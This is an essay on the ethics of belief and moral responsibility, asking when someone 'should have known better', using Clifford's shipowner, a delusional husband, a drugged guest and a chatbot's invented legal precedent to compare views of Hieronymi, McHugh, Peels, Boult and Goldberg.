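# Responsibility for False Beliefs: When an Agent Should Have Known Better

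## What does "should have known better" mean?

People say that someone should have known better when he keeps a false belief because he ignored evidence or never looked for it. Other false beliefs are not the believer's fault, for example because he was ill or drugged, trusted a good liar, or lived where no one could have found out the truth. Philosophers discuss this charge in two overlapping literatures. The ethics of belief concerns the norms for forming, keeping and giving up beliefs. Work on moral responsibility concerns, among other things, how much a person must have known to be blameworthy for what he did. People have recently begun to make the charge against AI systems too, since these produce false statements that would look careless if they came from a person.

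The classic example comes from *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), by the English mathematician William Clifford. A shipowner is about to send an emigrant ship to sea. The ship is old and poorly built and has often needed repairs, and he has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy. An overhaul would be expensive, so he tells himself that the ship has come home safely many times, that Providence will look after the families on board, and that it is ungenerous to suspect the builders. By the day it sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. The ship sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

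Clifford holds the owner guilty of the deaths, however sincere his belief, because he "had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and completed this voyage and many others. He says this would reduce the owner's guilt "not one jot", since the owner was merely lucky and not found out. Clifford judges the owner by how he came by his belief, regardless of whether it was true. "Should have known better" therefore has to mean more than "was wrong", and the fault behind it can be present even when the belief happens to be true.

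A companion story in the same essay concerns the duty to look for evidence. Agitators on an island publicly accuse the followers of a certain religion of stealing children. A commission clears the accused, and the agitators could easily have found the evidence of innocence through a fair inquiry. Unlike the shipowner, who smothered doubts he already had, they never investigated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Belief* (2010) accordingly presents two principles. One is Clifford's, that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for anyone" to believe on insufficient evidence. The other, as the philosopher Peter van Inwagen words it, is that it is wrong to ignore relevant evidence or to dismiss it in a facile way.

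Van Inwagen's wording is closer than Clifford's to the everyday charge, and a person can accept it about the shipowner while thinking Clifford's sentence far too strict. William James, who thought Clifford too strict, argued in 1896 that a person may believe beyond the evidence when the choice is live, momentous and unavoidable, and the evidence cannot settle it. This does not excuse the shipowner, because a survey of the hull could have settled his question and he preferred not to pay for one.

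### Three cases for comparison

Three invented cases can stand beside the shipowner's.

A man with a mental disorder believes that a double has replaced his wife. She answers questions that only his wife could answer, and his brother vouches for her, but nothing changes his mind. Psychiatrists call this a delusion, a fixed belief that occurs in a mental disorder and hardly changes in response to contrary evidence.

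A guest at a party drinks orange juice that someone has secretly drugged. An hour later she is certain that another guest is about to attack her, and she pushes him down the steps.

A lawyer asks a chatbot for a precedent, and it returns the name, date and summary of a decision that no court made. People often call this a hallucination. "False output" is more neutral because it leaves open whether the system believes anything.

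That last point shows why *belief* needs a definition. To believe something is to take it to be true, and a belief normally affects how a person acts. Clifford even said that a state with no influence on its holder's actions is not truly a belief. The husband clearly meets this test if he locks the bedroom door at night and will not eat what his wife cooks. The chatbot puts a sentence on a screen, but it is an open question whether anything that produces the sentence counts as a belief.

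*Evidence* is whatever bears on whether a belief is true. The husband's evidence includes his wife's answers and his brother's word, and he already has all of it. *Available evidence* also includes what a person could and should have obtained, such as the survey the shipowner never ordered. Theories differ on how much a person should have obtained.

*Justification* concerns the fit between a belief and the evidence for it. When the guest took her first sip, she believed that her glass held only orange juice. She had poured it herself and had no reason to suspect anyone. On most views her belief was justified, though it was false. A minority of philosophers, the radical externalists, hold that a false belief is never justified, and they must then explain why she seems so different from the shipowner. Boult (2021), in *Epistemic Blame*, gives their usual answer using two believers, one who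 reached a false belief by wishful thinking and one whom somebody carefully deceived. Neither belief is justified, on this view, but only the wishful thinker is blameworthy. So whichever theory of justification is right, deciding whether a belief is justified does not settle whether the believer is to blame for it.

Two kinds of plea can answer that further question, and P. F. Strawson (1962) describes both in *Freedom and Resentment* as ways to soften another's resentment. "He didn't know" and "He was pushed" concern the particular injury, and still treat the agent as someone from whom others can demand ordinary regard. "He's only a child" concerns the agent himself, and suggests that this demand was inappropriate to begin with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* credits Gary Watson with the now standard names for the two kinds, *excuses* and *exemptions* respectively.

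An excuse is a fact that removes or lessens blame for one failing in someone who can generally be held responsible. The guest has an excuse because she did not know about the drug. An exemption is a fact about an agent's capacities that makes it inappropriate to blame the agent, either altogether or in one area. If illness has destroyed the husband's ability to weigh evidence about his wife, he is exempt in that area, but he may still be responsible for a careless tax return.

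The border between the two is not sharp, and the guest's case is close to it. By the time she pushes the man, the drug has affected her judgement, and she doesn't know she has taken it. Strawson grouped "He wasn't himself" with the pleas of incapacity, in a subgroup he thought much less important than the one for childhood and lasting illness. "Excuse" is the better word for the guest because she is answerable again the next morning, but her excuse includes a brief loss of capacity as well as ignorance.

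An excuse also differs from a justification for an *act*. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, describe someone who spoons sugar into the tea without knowing that the sugar contains arsenic. They think this person has a perfectly good excuse. Putting arsenic in the tea was still wrong, because if ignorance had made it permissible, there would have been nothing to excuse.

### What exactly is the charge?

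The Spectator complained in January 1877 that Clifford was hardly justified in using the shipowner to illustrate the wickedness of credulity. Whatever the magazine's reasons, the example combines a badly founded belief, a financial motive and the deaths of those aboard. A reader appalled by the owner could be reacting to any of these, and "he should have known better" can express at least three separate charges.

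The mildest meaning of "should have known better" is that the belief was unreasonable because the evidence did not support it. This judges the belief but leaves open whether the believer is at fault. The husband's belief about his wife is unreasonable by any ordinary standard, but it would be cruel, and probably mistaken, to blame him for it.

A more serious charge is that the believer is to blame for believing as he did. Philosophers call this *epistemic blame* when the fault lies in believing or inquiring as such, apart from any moral harm. Brown, in *What Is Epistemic Blame?*, gives the example of someone who dogmatically keeps believing a claim after getting evidence that undermines it. In Boult's more trivial example, Max looks into Prince Harry's love life by reading unreliable tabloids, and his colleague Susan blames him for it. It would be absurd to call Max immoral, but Susan is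 doing more than judging his research to be poor, because blame stings in a way that such a judgment alone does not.

Losing trust in someone is not the same as blaming them in this sense, though the two are easily confused. In *Trust Reductions, Epistemic Blame, and Preventative Measures*, Heil (2025) describes an ageing mother who sends a large sum to an email fraudster posing as a Nigerian prince. Her child stops relying on her judgement about investments but does not blame her, because she is senile. Boult has argued that reducing one's trust in a person is the paradigm way of blaming them epistemically. Heil replies that it is a preventive measure, comparable to the non-punitive measures in criminal law that protect the public whether or not the offender was culpable. The mother's case supports Heil's view, because her child's caution responds to her unreliability, and plenty of people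 who have no excuse are unreliable too. Similarly, a lawyer can stop using the chatbot for case law without blaming it.

Some philosophers deny that epistemic blame exists. Some of them think people lack the control over their beliefs that blame requires, and others think blame is a moral notion with no separate epistemic kind. The objection about control is a bigger threat to "should have known better", because it would undercut any blame for a belief, whether moral or epistemic.

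Finally, the charge may be that the believer is to blame for what he did *because of* the belief, such as sending out the ship or pushing a man down the steps. Clifford considers the suggestion that this is the only real charge, since the owner could have been certain that his ship was sound and still have had her examined before trusting so many lives to her. Clifford agrees that even a man who cannot think otherwise can choose how to act, so he still has a duty to investigate, however strong his conviction. But he denies that one can condemn the action without condemning the belief, because a man who already holds a strong belief cannot investigate as fairly as one in honest doubt, and a belief that prompts no action today still shapes what he will accept and do later.

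This is a plausible account of the shipowner, but it doesn't prove that careless believing is morally wrong in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on the ethics of belief reconstructs the argument with an extra premise, that people have a *moral* obligation to meet their epistemic obligations. Clifford sometimes defends something like that premise by appealing to how much people rely on one another's word, and sometimes simply assumes it. Without it, the argument doesn't establish that Max's sloppy reading is a moral failing.

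Clifford's case of the safe voyage helps separate the charges against the shipowner. He has no deaths to answer for, but his belief is just as badly founded as if the ship had sunk, and so is his decision to stake other people's lives on it. Clifford concludes that he is equally guilty, which follows only if luck in how things turn out makes no difference to guilt. Someone who thinks luck does matter can still agree with Clifford about the belief.

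### Control and awareness

A person who causes harm is not always to blame for it. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion he had no reason to expect may be blameless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), philosophers usually also require that the agent had enough control over the action and was suitably aware of what he was doing. In the entry's example, John presses a wall button that starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. Even if nobody forced him to press it, he may have been unaware that he was starting the treadmill, that doing so was wrong or had the features that made it wrong, that someone could get hurt, or that he had an alternative. Philosophers dispute whether blame requires awareness of all four. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems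 to have an excuse.

The awareness condition makes "should have known better" puzzling, since a person who should have known better did *not* know. Most philosophers respond with the idea of *culpable ignorance*. Ignorance here usually means the lack of a true belief, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* explains, so it includes the shipowner's confident mistake as well as having no belief at all. If John walked past a conspicuous sign warning that the button starts the treadmill, his ignorance may be his own fault, and then on the common view it does not fully excuse him. Philosophers agree much less on what makes it his fault. Some look for an earlier moment when he knowingly neglected to inform himself, while others think it is enough that he was capable of noticing.

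### Missing, unusable or neglected evidence

A person can hold a false belief because he could not get the evidence against it, because he had the evidence but could not use it, or because he could have used the evidence but did not. On the face of it, only the person in the third case should have known better.

The guest's belief about her orange juice is false because she lacked evidence. She could not have seen or tasted the drug, and nobody could reasonably expect her to have the juice tested at a party. The husband has enough evidence, but where his wife is concerned he may lack *reasons-responsiveness*, the capacity to recognise reasons and to change one's beliefs or acts accordingly. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose account of responsibility rests on this capacity, describe a person acting under hypnosis as someone who would behave the same way no matter what reasons there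 were. Similarly, the husband's belief, by stipulation, would not have changed even with better evidence. Clifford's shipowner, by contrast, recognised the evidence well enough that his doubts preyed on him and made him unhappy, and he needed to suppress them.

Other people are harder to classify. Clifford mentions "simple souls who have never known better", brought up from the cradle with a horror of doubt. If his judgement seems harsh on them, he says, the serious question is who taught them to be so. Their capacities may be sound and the evidence may be nearby, but their upbringing keeps them from considering it. He is far sterner with the man who lacks evidence because he purposely avoids any book or company that might unsettle his belief. When a busy man pleads that he has no time to study the question, Clifford replies that he should then have no time to believe.

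The chatbot may not fit anywhere in this scheme. Saying that it neglected evidence assumes that it had evidence and could have used it.

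## Can people be to blame for beliefs they did not choose?

To say that the shipowner could have used his evidence is to suggest that his belief was in some way up to him. But people do not choose a belief as they choose whether to raise a hand or order a survey. If blame is fair only for what someone chose, the owner may have to answer for sending out the ship and yet not for believing that it was sound. Philosophers call whatever control people have over their beliefs *doxastic control*. The argument that people have too little of it for blame runs like this:

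1. A person is to blame for something only if he has voluntary control over it.
2. No one has voluntary control over his beliefs.
3. Therefore no one is to blame for a belief.

Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that the nature of belief makes it impossible to believe things at will, whereas people merely happen to be unable to blush at will. Beliefs aim at truth, he thought, so a state that someone could adopt whether or not it was true would not be a belief. In 1988 William Alston claimed only that people lack the ability to believe at will. *In defense of doxastic blame* (Rettler 2017) repeats his test, which is to try, right now, to believe that the United States is still a British colony. People do talk of choosing what to believe about politics or religion, where the evidence is less clear. Alston's answer was that either the way the evidence strikes them produces the belief, or they don't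 hold the belief and only act as if it were true.

Premise 2 has everyday support too. McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, imagines a huge reward for believing that it rained on Aristotle's thirtieth birthday. You might want the belief badly and still fail to acquire it. You also can't put off believing something for five minutes, or believe it only on Tuesdays. You can, however, do things that will give you a belief. Hieronymi (2008), in *Responsibility for Believing*, borrows an example from Richard Feldman in which someone who wants to believe that the lights are off turns them off, but only flipping the switch is voluntary.

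A minority, including Sharon Ryan and Matthias Steup, still defend a kind of voluntary control over belief, because working out what to believe resembles working out what to do. Most critics of the argument instead attack premise 1, with good reason, since it would also rule out blame for intentions. Suppose someone offers you money for intending to drink an unpleasant toxin, whether or not you then drink it. If you see no point in drinking it, you cannot form the intention just to get the money. In Hieronymi's example, a man's partner is unhappy that he doesn't intend to marry her. To please her, he would gladly have the intention so long as he never had to marry, but he can't have it on those terms. Yet people do blame one another for intending to betray a friend, even when nothing comes of it, and McHugh doubts that anyone could be responsible for actions without being responsible for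 the intentions behind them. So premise 1 is false as it stands. It is harder to say what should replace it, and the candidates have different implications for the shipowner and the husband with the delusion.

### Answering for a belief

Hieronymi accepts that belief is not voluntary, but thinks that what makes it involuntary also makes people responsible for it. She starts from a thin notion of responsibility that she calls *answerability*. A person is answerable for something if others can rightly ask him for his reasons, if he had any. The idea comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, who noticed that anyone who acts intentionally is open to the question "Why are you doing that?" He may reply "for no reason", just as he may reply "none" when someone asks how much money he has in his pocket. But if he says "I didn't know I was doing it", he rejects the question, as he would reject the one about money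 by saying "I have no pockets". Hieronymi explains that anyone who asks him why he is doing something assumes he has settled for himself whether to do it. Anyone who asks him why he believes something makes a similar assumption. To believe that the ship is sound is to have settled whether it is sound, so others can ask the owner what settled it for him.

This also explains why people can't form a belief just because they are offered a reward for it. Money for believing that the ship is sound bears on whether the belief would be good to have, not on whether the ship is sound, and nobody can settle a question using considerations that he doesn't think are relevant to it. Hieronymi denies that this inability is a shortcoming. People control their beliefs by thinking about the world, and changing their view of it is changing their beliefs. A person's answers about what is true and what matters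 make up the part of him that others assess when they praise or blame him. His beliefs are therefore among the things for which he is most fundamentally responsible, in a way that he is not responsible for his allergies or the state of his flat.

The shipowner can cite the ship's record and Providence as reasons for believing the ship is safe. These are poor reasons, and they show how little weight he gave to the danger to the passengers. The cost of an overhaul is not evidence about the hull, so on Hieronymi's view it can't have been his reason for believing the ship was safe. It must have influenced him less directly, by making bad evidence look good or by leading him to avoid thinking about his doubts.

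Unfortunately, the husband has also settled whether the woman in his house is his wife, and he may be able to explain at length why he thinks she isn't. Being able to give reasons on request can't be the whole test anyway, since a chatbot can do that. Hieronymi mentions in a note that someone might want to exclude beliefs due to phobias or hypnosis, calls this difficult terrain, and leaves the question open. She can do so because she only needs to show that responsibility does not depend on voluntariness, but we need an answer to decide whether the husband should have known better.

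Osborne, in *A Social Solution to the Puzzle of Doxastic Responsibility*, considers people who get beliefs from a hypnotist or from "belief pills". He proposes that they are answerable for such a belief only if it is linked to their own judgements and habits of reasoning, and only if those judgements and habits did not come from something that bypassed their rational capacities. This excludes a belief unconnected to anything else the person thinks. It doesn't clearly exclude the husband's belief, because he reasons from it and defends it, and it is unclear whether an illness that distorts reasoning counts as bypassing it.

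Osborne also allows that people can be answerable for beliefs they cannot change. Rik Peels objects that it makes no sense to hold someone responsible for something he could have done nothing about. Osborne replies that being answerable is separate from being to blame, so we can ask someone for his reasons, and criticise them, while excusing him from blame. That would be a decent way to treat the husband. But it means that answerability alone doesn't show that the shipowner is to blame, and we still need to know who has an excuse.

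Osborne's more original point is about why the owner owes his reasons to anybody. A careless believer often can't tell his critics to mind their own business, as an imprudent man can, because people depend on one another for information and for the success of what they do together, so one person's bad beliefs can harm another. The emigrants depended on the owner in this way. Osborne extends the point even to a hermit on an island. If shipwrecked people wash up and ask him where the food is, they can reasonably expect him to have grounds for what he tells them.

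### Responding to reasons

McHugh agrees with the defenders of premise 1 that responsibility requires some kind of control. Without it, he thinks, nobody could explain why people are to blame for foolish beliefs but not for headaches. But he thinks the relevant kind is *attitudinal control*, which people exercise whenever they revise a belief directly in response to reasons. For example, someone who sees rain comes to believe that it is raining without first intending to believe it. McHugh argues that some changes of mind must work like this. If a person could only reason his way to a belief by first intending to have it, he would also have to reason his way to that intention, which would require a further intention, and so on, so he could never begin.

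McHugh holds that responsibility for a belief requires reasons-responsiveness, which he divides, following Fischer and Ravizza, into *receptivity* and *reactivity*. Receptivity is the capacity to recognise what reasons there are, and reactivity is the capacity to change one's belief to match the reasons one thinks one has. To test for these capacities, we keep fixed the process that produced the belief, such as perception, memory or reasoning, and ask what would have happened if the evidence had been different. The process must also be the believer's own, which rules out a device secretly implanted in his brain.

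Paranoid delusions are McHugh's example of failed receptivity. People who have them explain away whatever anyone tells them, or even take it as further support, and McHugh thinks they are not responsible for these beliefs. Repressed beliefs, and prejudices that someone sincerely disowns but still seems to have, are failures of reactivity, since they persist even when the person judges that nothing supports them. A wishful thinker, by contrast, can be responsible for his belief if there are situations in which he would not have believed what he wished.

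This gives the simplest account of the difference between the two men. If a surveyor had put his boot through the hull, the shipowner would presumably have stopped believing that the ship was sound. The husband has already been given comparable evidence by his wife and his brother, and he did not change his mind.

McHugh requires responsiveness across "an appropriate range" of situations, but it is hard to say how much is enough. A more stubborn shipowner would have found something wrong with any surveyor who brought bad news. The more thoroughly he would have resisted, the more his belief looks like a delusion, yet it would be strange if stubbornness excused him. McHugh answers that a deluded person is *incapable* of recognising the reasons against his belief, whereas an irrational person is capable of it. That distinction seems right, but a belief's resistance to evidence isn't enough to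 tell us whether the person is deluded or irrational.

Anthony Booth has raised two other objections. He doubts that there is any freedom beyond voluntary control, since anyone who acts intentionally seems to act freely. McHugh's counterexample is the compulsive hand-washer, who intends to wash her hands but cannot avoid intending it. Booth also argues that if the evidence permits a person either to believe something or to suspend judgement, and he believes it, something other than the pursuit of truth must have tipped him. McHugh isn't sure that such cases exist for belief, but he compares them to a builder who picks the prettier of two equally solid ways of laying bricks and is still trying to provide shelter. A shipowner who pleaded that his evidence was mixed could take some comfort from this, but only if it really did permit him to believe that the ship was sound.

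McHugh deliberately leaves out how people decide when to look for more evidence and when to treat a question as settled. This omission matters for Clifford's agitators, who may have responded sensibly enough to the rumours they had heard but were wrong not to look further.

### Influencing beliefs indirectly

Peels makes such failures central in his book *Responsible Belief* (2017). He accepts that no one has a duty to believe a particular thing, because no one can believe something just by intending to. But people can intentionally influence what they come to believe. According to Björnsson's review of the book, Peels means that they have voluntary control over the mechanisms that form their beliefs, their cognitive situation and their intellectual virtues. People have duties to use that control well, and a belief that results from breaking such a duty is blameworthy unless the person has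 an excuse.

The shipowner broke such a duty when he talked himself out of his doubts and ordered no survey. The husband probably has the excuse Peels calls force, which covers people who could not have avoided believing as they did. If he had no idea that he was ill, he also has Peels's excuse of ignorance against a critic who says he could have gone to a doctor.

For Peels, that second excuse applies whenever someone is blamelessly ignorant of his duty, of his ability to do it or of the consequences for his beliefs. A blameworthy belief must therefore trace back to an act of *akrasia*, in which someone acts against his own better judgement. The shipowner meets this condition because his doubts troubled him, but the agitators might not if they sincerely thought that they already knew enough. Peels answers that akrasia is common, since people often believe that they are neglecting an intellectual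 duty even when they aren't consciously thinking it. Other philosophers who accept a similar requirement think such acts are rare. Some of them also give a regress argument that nearly all ignorance is blameless, using the involuntariness of belief as a premise.

Björnsson thinks Peels has missed a kind of blame, which Björnsson calls skill blame. A chess player who loses may decide that her position was hopeless, or that she was at fault for overlooking an obvious reply. In the second case she blames herself. She doesn't feel guilty, and nobody ought to be indignant with her, but she is doing more than noting that she played badly. She need not have neglected any duty beforehand, because the fault was in the move. Someone who weighs his evidence badly can blame himself in the same way. If Björnsson is right, a person who has all the evidence and the ability to weigh it can be at fault for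 weighing it badly, however conscientiously he prepared. This seems to fit how people talk about mistakes, though it is much milder than the blame Clifford wanted to place on the shipowner.

Rettler also holds that control over belief is indirect, but she requires a narrower ability. On her view, a person has the required control over a belief if he can intentionally reflect on it and the reflection can change it for the better. He might ask himself what his reasons are, whether he is biased, or whether he has forgotten something. He doesn't need to have reflected, as long as he could have. The only intention involved is to reflect, not to believe anything in particular.

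Rettler argues for this from the purpose of blame. When we blame someone for a belief, she says, we demand that he acknowledge that he believed badly, and this demand is pointless if he cannot consider his reasons as reasons. A small child may think that monsters live in the wardrobe, and a dog may keep treating a frequent, harmless visitor as a threat. Both are sensitive to evidence up to a point, but neither can step back and ask whether the evidence is any good. For the same reason, Rettler thinks it is not enough to be able to do something that would improve one's beliefs. She imagines a hat that makes its wearer believe in line with the evidence. Someone incapable of reflection could put it on, but he couldn't understand why he should.

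If reflection could not shift the husband's belief, then on Rettler's view it would be illegitimate to blame him for it. The shipowner is a harder case for her than he first appears, because he did reflect. He went over the ship's history and the honesty of its builders, and ended up sincerely convinced. Hilary Kornblith has argued that much reflection is like this. People scrutinise evidence that contradicts their beliefs and take favourable evidence at face value, so thinking harder mostly makes them more confident. Other influences cannot be detected by reflection at all, such as a tendency to judge whichever product is furthest to the right to be the best. Kornblith concludes that asking people to introspect more carefully is "entirely useless in many of these cases".

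Rettler replies partly by citing other experiments, from a review by Roy Baumeister and colleagues. People who expected to have to explain their reasoning solved problems more successfully. In another study, people usually gave more to an identifiable victim than to a cause described in statistics, but prompting them to deliberate counteracted the effect. Rettler accepts that blame would be illegitimate wherever reflection can't help, even if the evidence showed that it never helps. Her view therefore makes blame for beliefs depend on when reflection helps, an empirical question that nobody has fully answered. In the shipowner's case, his original doubts suggest that an honest attempt to reflect would have gone differently from the one he made.

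None of these views can cover every case of "should have known better". McHugh's best explains why the husband is different, and Peels's is the only one built around failures to inquire. They can be combined, since a person may both weigh his evidence badly and neglect to look for more.

### What is someone doing when he blames a believer?

Even if blame for beliefs is sometimes fair, it isn't obvious what that blame is. Many philosophers have assumed that blame consists of emotions like resentment and indignation, but Boult's survey *Epistemic Blame* raises two objections. People can blame without feeling much, as when someone reads about a burglary in the morning paper and blames the burglar. Resentment also often seems out of place for a purely intellectual failing. Susan, for example, is unlikely to resent Max for trusting the tabloids about Prince Harry.

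Jessica Brown adapts George Sher's theory of moral blame, on which blame is a set of dispositions that a particular belief and desire produce together. When Susan blames Max for a belief, she believes that he has "believed badly", which for Brown means roughly that he has culpably violated an epistemic norm, and she wishes that he hadn't. This belief and desire dispose her to reproach him, to feel upset and to ask what he was thinking. Her blame can take many forms, depending on which of these dispositions she acts on, and it doesn't require resentment. An obvious objection is that people can blame someone without wishing that he had done better, as when a scientist blames a rival for a sloppy inference but is delighted that he made it.

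Boult replaces the desire with a change in a relationship, an idea he takes from T. M. Scanlon's theory of moral blame. Members of an epistemic community expect one another to meet certain standards in their thinking, and they intend to take one another's word unless they have a reason not to. Suppose a friend turns out to be dogmatic about human influence on the climate. On Boult's view, you blame him when you judge that he has fallen short of what this relationship requires and adjust your intentions or expectations accordingly, for example by no longer taking his word on the climate. The case of the delighted scientist fits this view, since he can trust his rival less and still be pleased.

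In *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification*, Adam Piovarchy argues that this account cannot separate blameworthy believers from excused ones. Suppose a child, someone raised in a cult and someone on drugs each believe something on bad grounds. We should trust them less without blaming them, as with the senile mother in Heil's example. But they all fall short of the ideal of a reliable informant, so on this account lowering our trust in them would seem to count as blaming them. The same applies to the guest with the drugged orange juice.

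Piovarchy traces the problem to a difference between Boult and Scanlon. If a friend who promised to help you move house is now in a coma, you stop expecting his help, but you don't blame him, because his absence isn't evidence of how much he cares about you. On Scanlon's theory, the excuse works by showing that the bad attitude was never there. On Boult's account, reliability is what matters, and an excuse does not restore it, so the guest is just as unreliable after we learn about the drug.

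Boult tries to repair the account by building excuses into the expectations, so that we expect people to avoid epistemic failings unless they have a legitimate excuse. Piovarchy objects that someone with an excuse then hasn't violated our expectations, which makes him look just like someone whose belief was justified. We would also need an independent theory of excuses to apply the rule, and once we had one, appealing to relationships would add little. Another possible repair is to limit blame to beliefs that come from intellectual vices, such as dogmatism. But a clever person who falls for an obvious scam can be to blame even if the mistake is out of character, and a brainwashed person may have acquired dogmatic habits and still be excused.

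I think the objection succeeds against any version that relies mainly on loss of trust. Brown's account avoids it by requiring the blamer to believe that the failing was culpable, but it takes culpability for granted. That is no great fault in a theory of what blame *is*, but it means we can't use either theory to decide whether the shipowner deserves blame. To decide that, we have to return to his capacities and what he did with them.

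### Is blame the right response at all?

Neil Levy and Antti Kauppinen are both sceptical of epistemic blame. Levy objects that people lack the control over their beliefs that blame requires. Kauppinen considers blame a moral notion and prefers to say that we hold people epistemically accountable. Linda Zagzebski treats epistemology as a branch of ethics, which leaves little room for a separate, epistemic kind of blame. Standing may also matter, since Susan may have no business blaming Max for his poor research if it harms no one.

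The usual argument on the other side is that epistemology resembles ethics. Both concern reasons, permissions and what one ought to do or believe, and since blame goes with these things in ethics, we should expect something similar in epistemology. Boult admits that the argument is not especially strong on its own. Osborne's point about dependence helps more with the question of standing, since Max's colleagues may one day have to rely on how he finds things out.

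Piovarchy rejects Boult's theory but defends epistemic blame by its function. People dislike being blamed, so they learn to anticipate it, and in time they become more responsive to evidence for its own sake. He borrows this idea from Manuel Vargas, who applied it to moral blame. It gives the practice a purpose, but Boult notes that there may be better ways to teach people to reason. A sceptic like Levy could also agree that blame is useful and still think it unfair. Vargas's distinction between the practice and individual acts of blame helps a little with this objection, since the good effects justify having the practice, but each act still has to rest on what the person did.

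A sceptic could also replace blame with shame. People are often ashamed of things they never chose, such as an accent or a poor family, so shame doesn't seem to require responsibility. If so, the shipowner could fittingly be ashamed of how easily he fooled himself, whether or not he could have helped it. But the husband could just as fittingly be ashamed of his belief after he recovers, and many patients might well be. Yet a friend would want to tell him that he has nothing to reproach himself for, and nobody could honestly say that to the shipowner. Shame may be what people feel after believing something foolish, but "you should have known better" also implies that the person could have known better.

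## When is evidence available enough that someone should have had it?

Almost anyone with a false belief could have known better in some sense. The guest could have had her orange juice tested, though nobody would expect her to, as they would expect the shipowner to have his ship surveyed. So the fact that evidence existed and a person could have obtained it can't be enough to show that she should have had it. Philosophers disagree about what else is required, and some deny that evidence a person never had can make her belief any less justified.

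Suppose a doctor stopped reading medical journals five years ago. Since then, researchers have shown that a drug she often prescribes can kill people with high blood pressure. She gives it to a new patient without checking his blood pressure, and he dies. She believed the drug was safe for him, and everything she had learned at medical school or seen in her own practice supported that belief.

### Only the evidence she has

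Earl Conee and Richard Feldman would probably say that the doctor's belief was justified. They gave the standard statement of *evidentialism* in 1985, and Matheson's *Evidentialism & Normative Expectations* defends the view against more recent critics. On their view, believing something, disbelieving it or suspending judgement about it is justified at a given time if and only if it fits the evidence the person has at that time, however she came by it. Conee and Feldman accept that "epistemically irresponsible actions" can lead to justified beliefs, so they can still criticise the doctor for neglecting her journals, but they treat this as a separate fault. Feldman holds that whether to look for more evidence is a moral or prudential question, so on his view the doctor did wrong by putting her patients at risk.

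This has a serious argument behind it, though it may look like an evasion. When she wrote the prescription, she had good evidence that the drug was safe, and there was no contrary evidence from studies or patients. It would have been odd for her to suspend judgement, and odder still to believe that the drug would kill him.

Flores and Woodard (2023), in *Epistemic norms on evidence-gathering*, reject the narrow view but report several other arguments for it. Thomas Kelly says that a person's reasons for running an experiment depend on her goals, but what she should believe once the results are in does not. Brian Hedden says that rationality can't require people to seek evidence on matters they don't care about, since nobody has to spend the rest of her life reading Wikipedia. Stewart Cohen thinks that anyone who demands a search for further evidence has confused rationality with curiosity.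 These arguments do little to excuse the doctor, since she presumably cares whether her prescriptions are safe.

She may be easier to fault on the narrow view than it first appears. She knows that medicine changes and that she has stopped following it. That knowledge is also evidence, and it lowers the probability that what she learned is still correct. If she ignores it, her belief may not fit even the evidence she has.

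A better test is someone who has no such warning, and Matheson takes an example from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. Minh is a lawyer who spent most of last year mastering the law relevant to a lawsuit. He knows that this area of law rarely changes, and a colleague he trusts has assured him, wrongly, that nothing has changed since. Minh's evidence supports his belief, but his job required him to check anyway. We can remove the warning from the doctor's case too by supposing that a well-informed colleague told her last week that there was no new research on the drug.

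### What others may expect someone to know

Goldberg thinks that people like Minh can fall short even though nothing in their own evidence would have told them so. In *Should have known* (2017) he says that a person should have known something when three conditions hold:

1. Someone else has, or would have, legitimate expectations about what she knows or how well she has informed herself.
2. Meeting those expectations would require her to know the thing in question.
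3. She does not know it.

Goldberg regards it as uncontroversial that these conditions are enough. He also claims, more controversially, that people sometimes meet all three even when their evidence left them in no position to know. The doctor's patient need not have heard of the studies, but he expects her to keep up with research on what she prescribes, and if she had, she would have known about the danger.

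Goldberg thinks legitimate expectations have two main sources. One is a social practice in which the person has a role, such as medicine or law. The other is the general standards of morality and good believing, which entitle us to expect some things of anyone, whatever their job. For example, we can expect most people to recognise how others feel. Both kinds of expectation entitle us to demand something of a person, not just to predict it. Football supporters can predict that a player will run fast, because most do, but they have no right to demand it of a slow player, because no rule of the game requires it.

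This sorts the earlier cases fairly well. The emigrants had a right to expect the shipowner to know the state of his ship, while nobody had a right to expect the guest to know what someone had slipped into her juice. The husband with the delusion is a harder case, because a woman can normally expect her husband to recognise her, and he meets all three conditions unless his illness cancels that expectation.

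Goldberg could accept this result, because he denies that "she should have known" entails "she is to blame for not knowing". He doesn't even require that she had a reasonable way of finding out. Critics may object that it makes no sense to say people ought to do what they can't. Goldberg replies that "should" here often reflects what others rightly expect, and he sees no reason to limit those expectations to what the person can do. Feldman had argued similarly, using what he called *role oughts*. A surgeon ought to have steady hands, even one who has developed a tremor.

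The blame may also belong to someone else. Goldberg mentions a case in which no sanitation worker has seen that the bins are full. Arguably, the sanitation department should have known, even if no worker was careless. If the doctor's hospital had promised to send its staff all new safety warnings and then forgotten, her patients could still say that she should have known, but much of the blame would be the hospital's.

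So Goldberg's "should have known" is a weaker charge than the reproach "you should have known better", which implies some fault in the person. To justify the reproach, we would also have to show that the doctor has no excuse, and some philosophers would further require that she knowingly neglected her reading.

### Can evidence she never saw undermine her belief?

Goldberg also thinks these failures affect the belief itself. In his example, Jackie and Jill, a married couple, keep a shopping list on the fridge, and each expects the other to read it before going to the shop. Jackie goes without looking. When she last read the list, three days earlier, it said only apples, so she believes they need only apples. Jill has since added milk. Jill tells her she had no right to believe that, which is almost exactly Clifford's complaint about the shipowner.

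Goldberg calls this *normative defeat*. Jackie's belief fits the evidence she has, but Jill was entitled to expect her to read the list. If Jackie had read it, her evidence would no longer have supported the belief. Goldberg concludes that the belief is not justified. If he is right, the doctor's belief wasn't justified either, and Conee and Feldman's account of justification is false.

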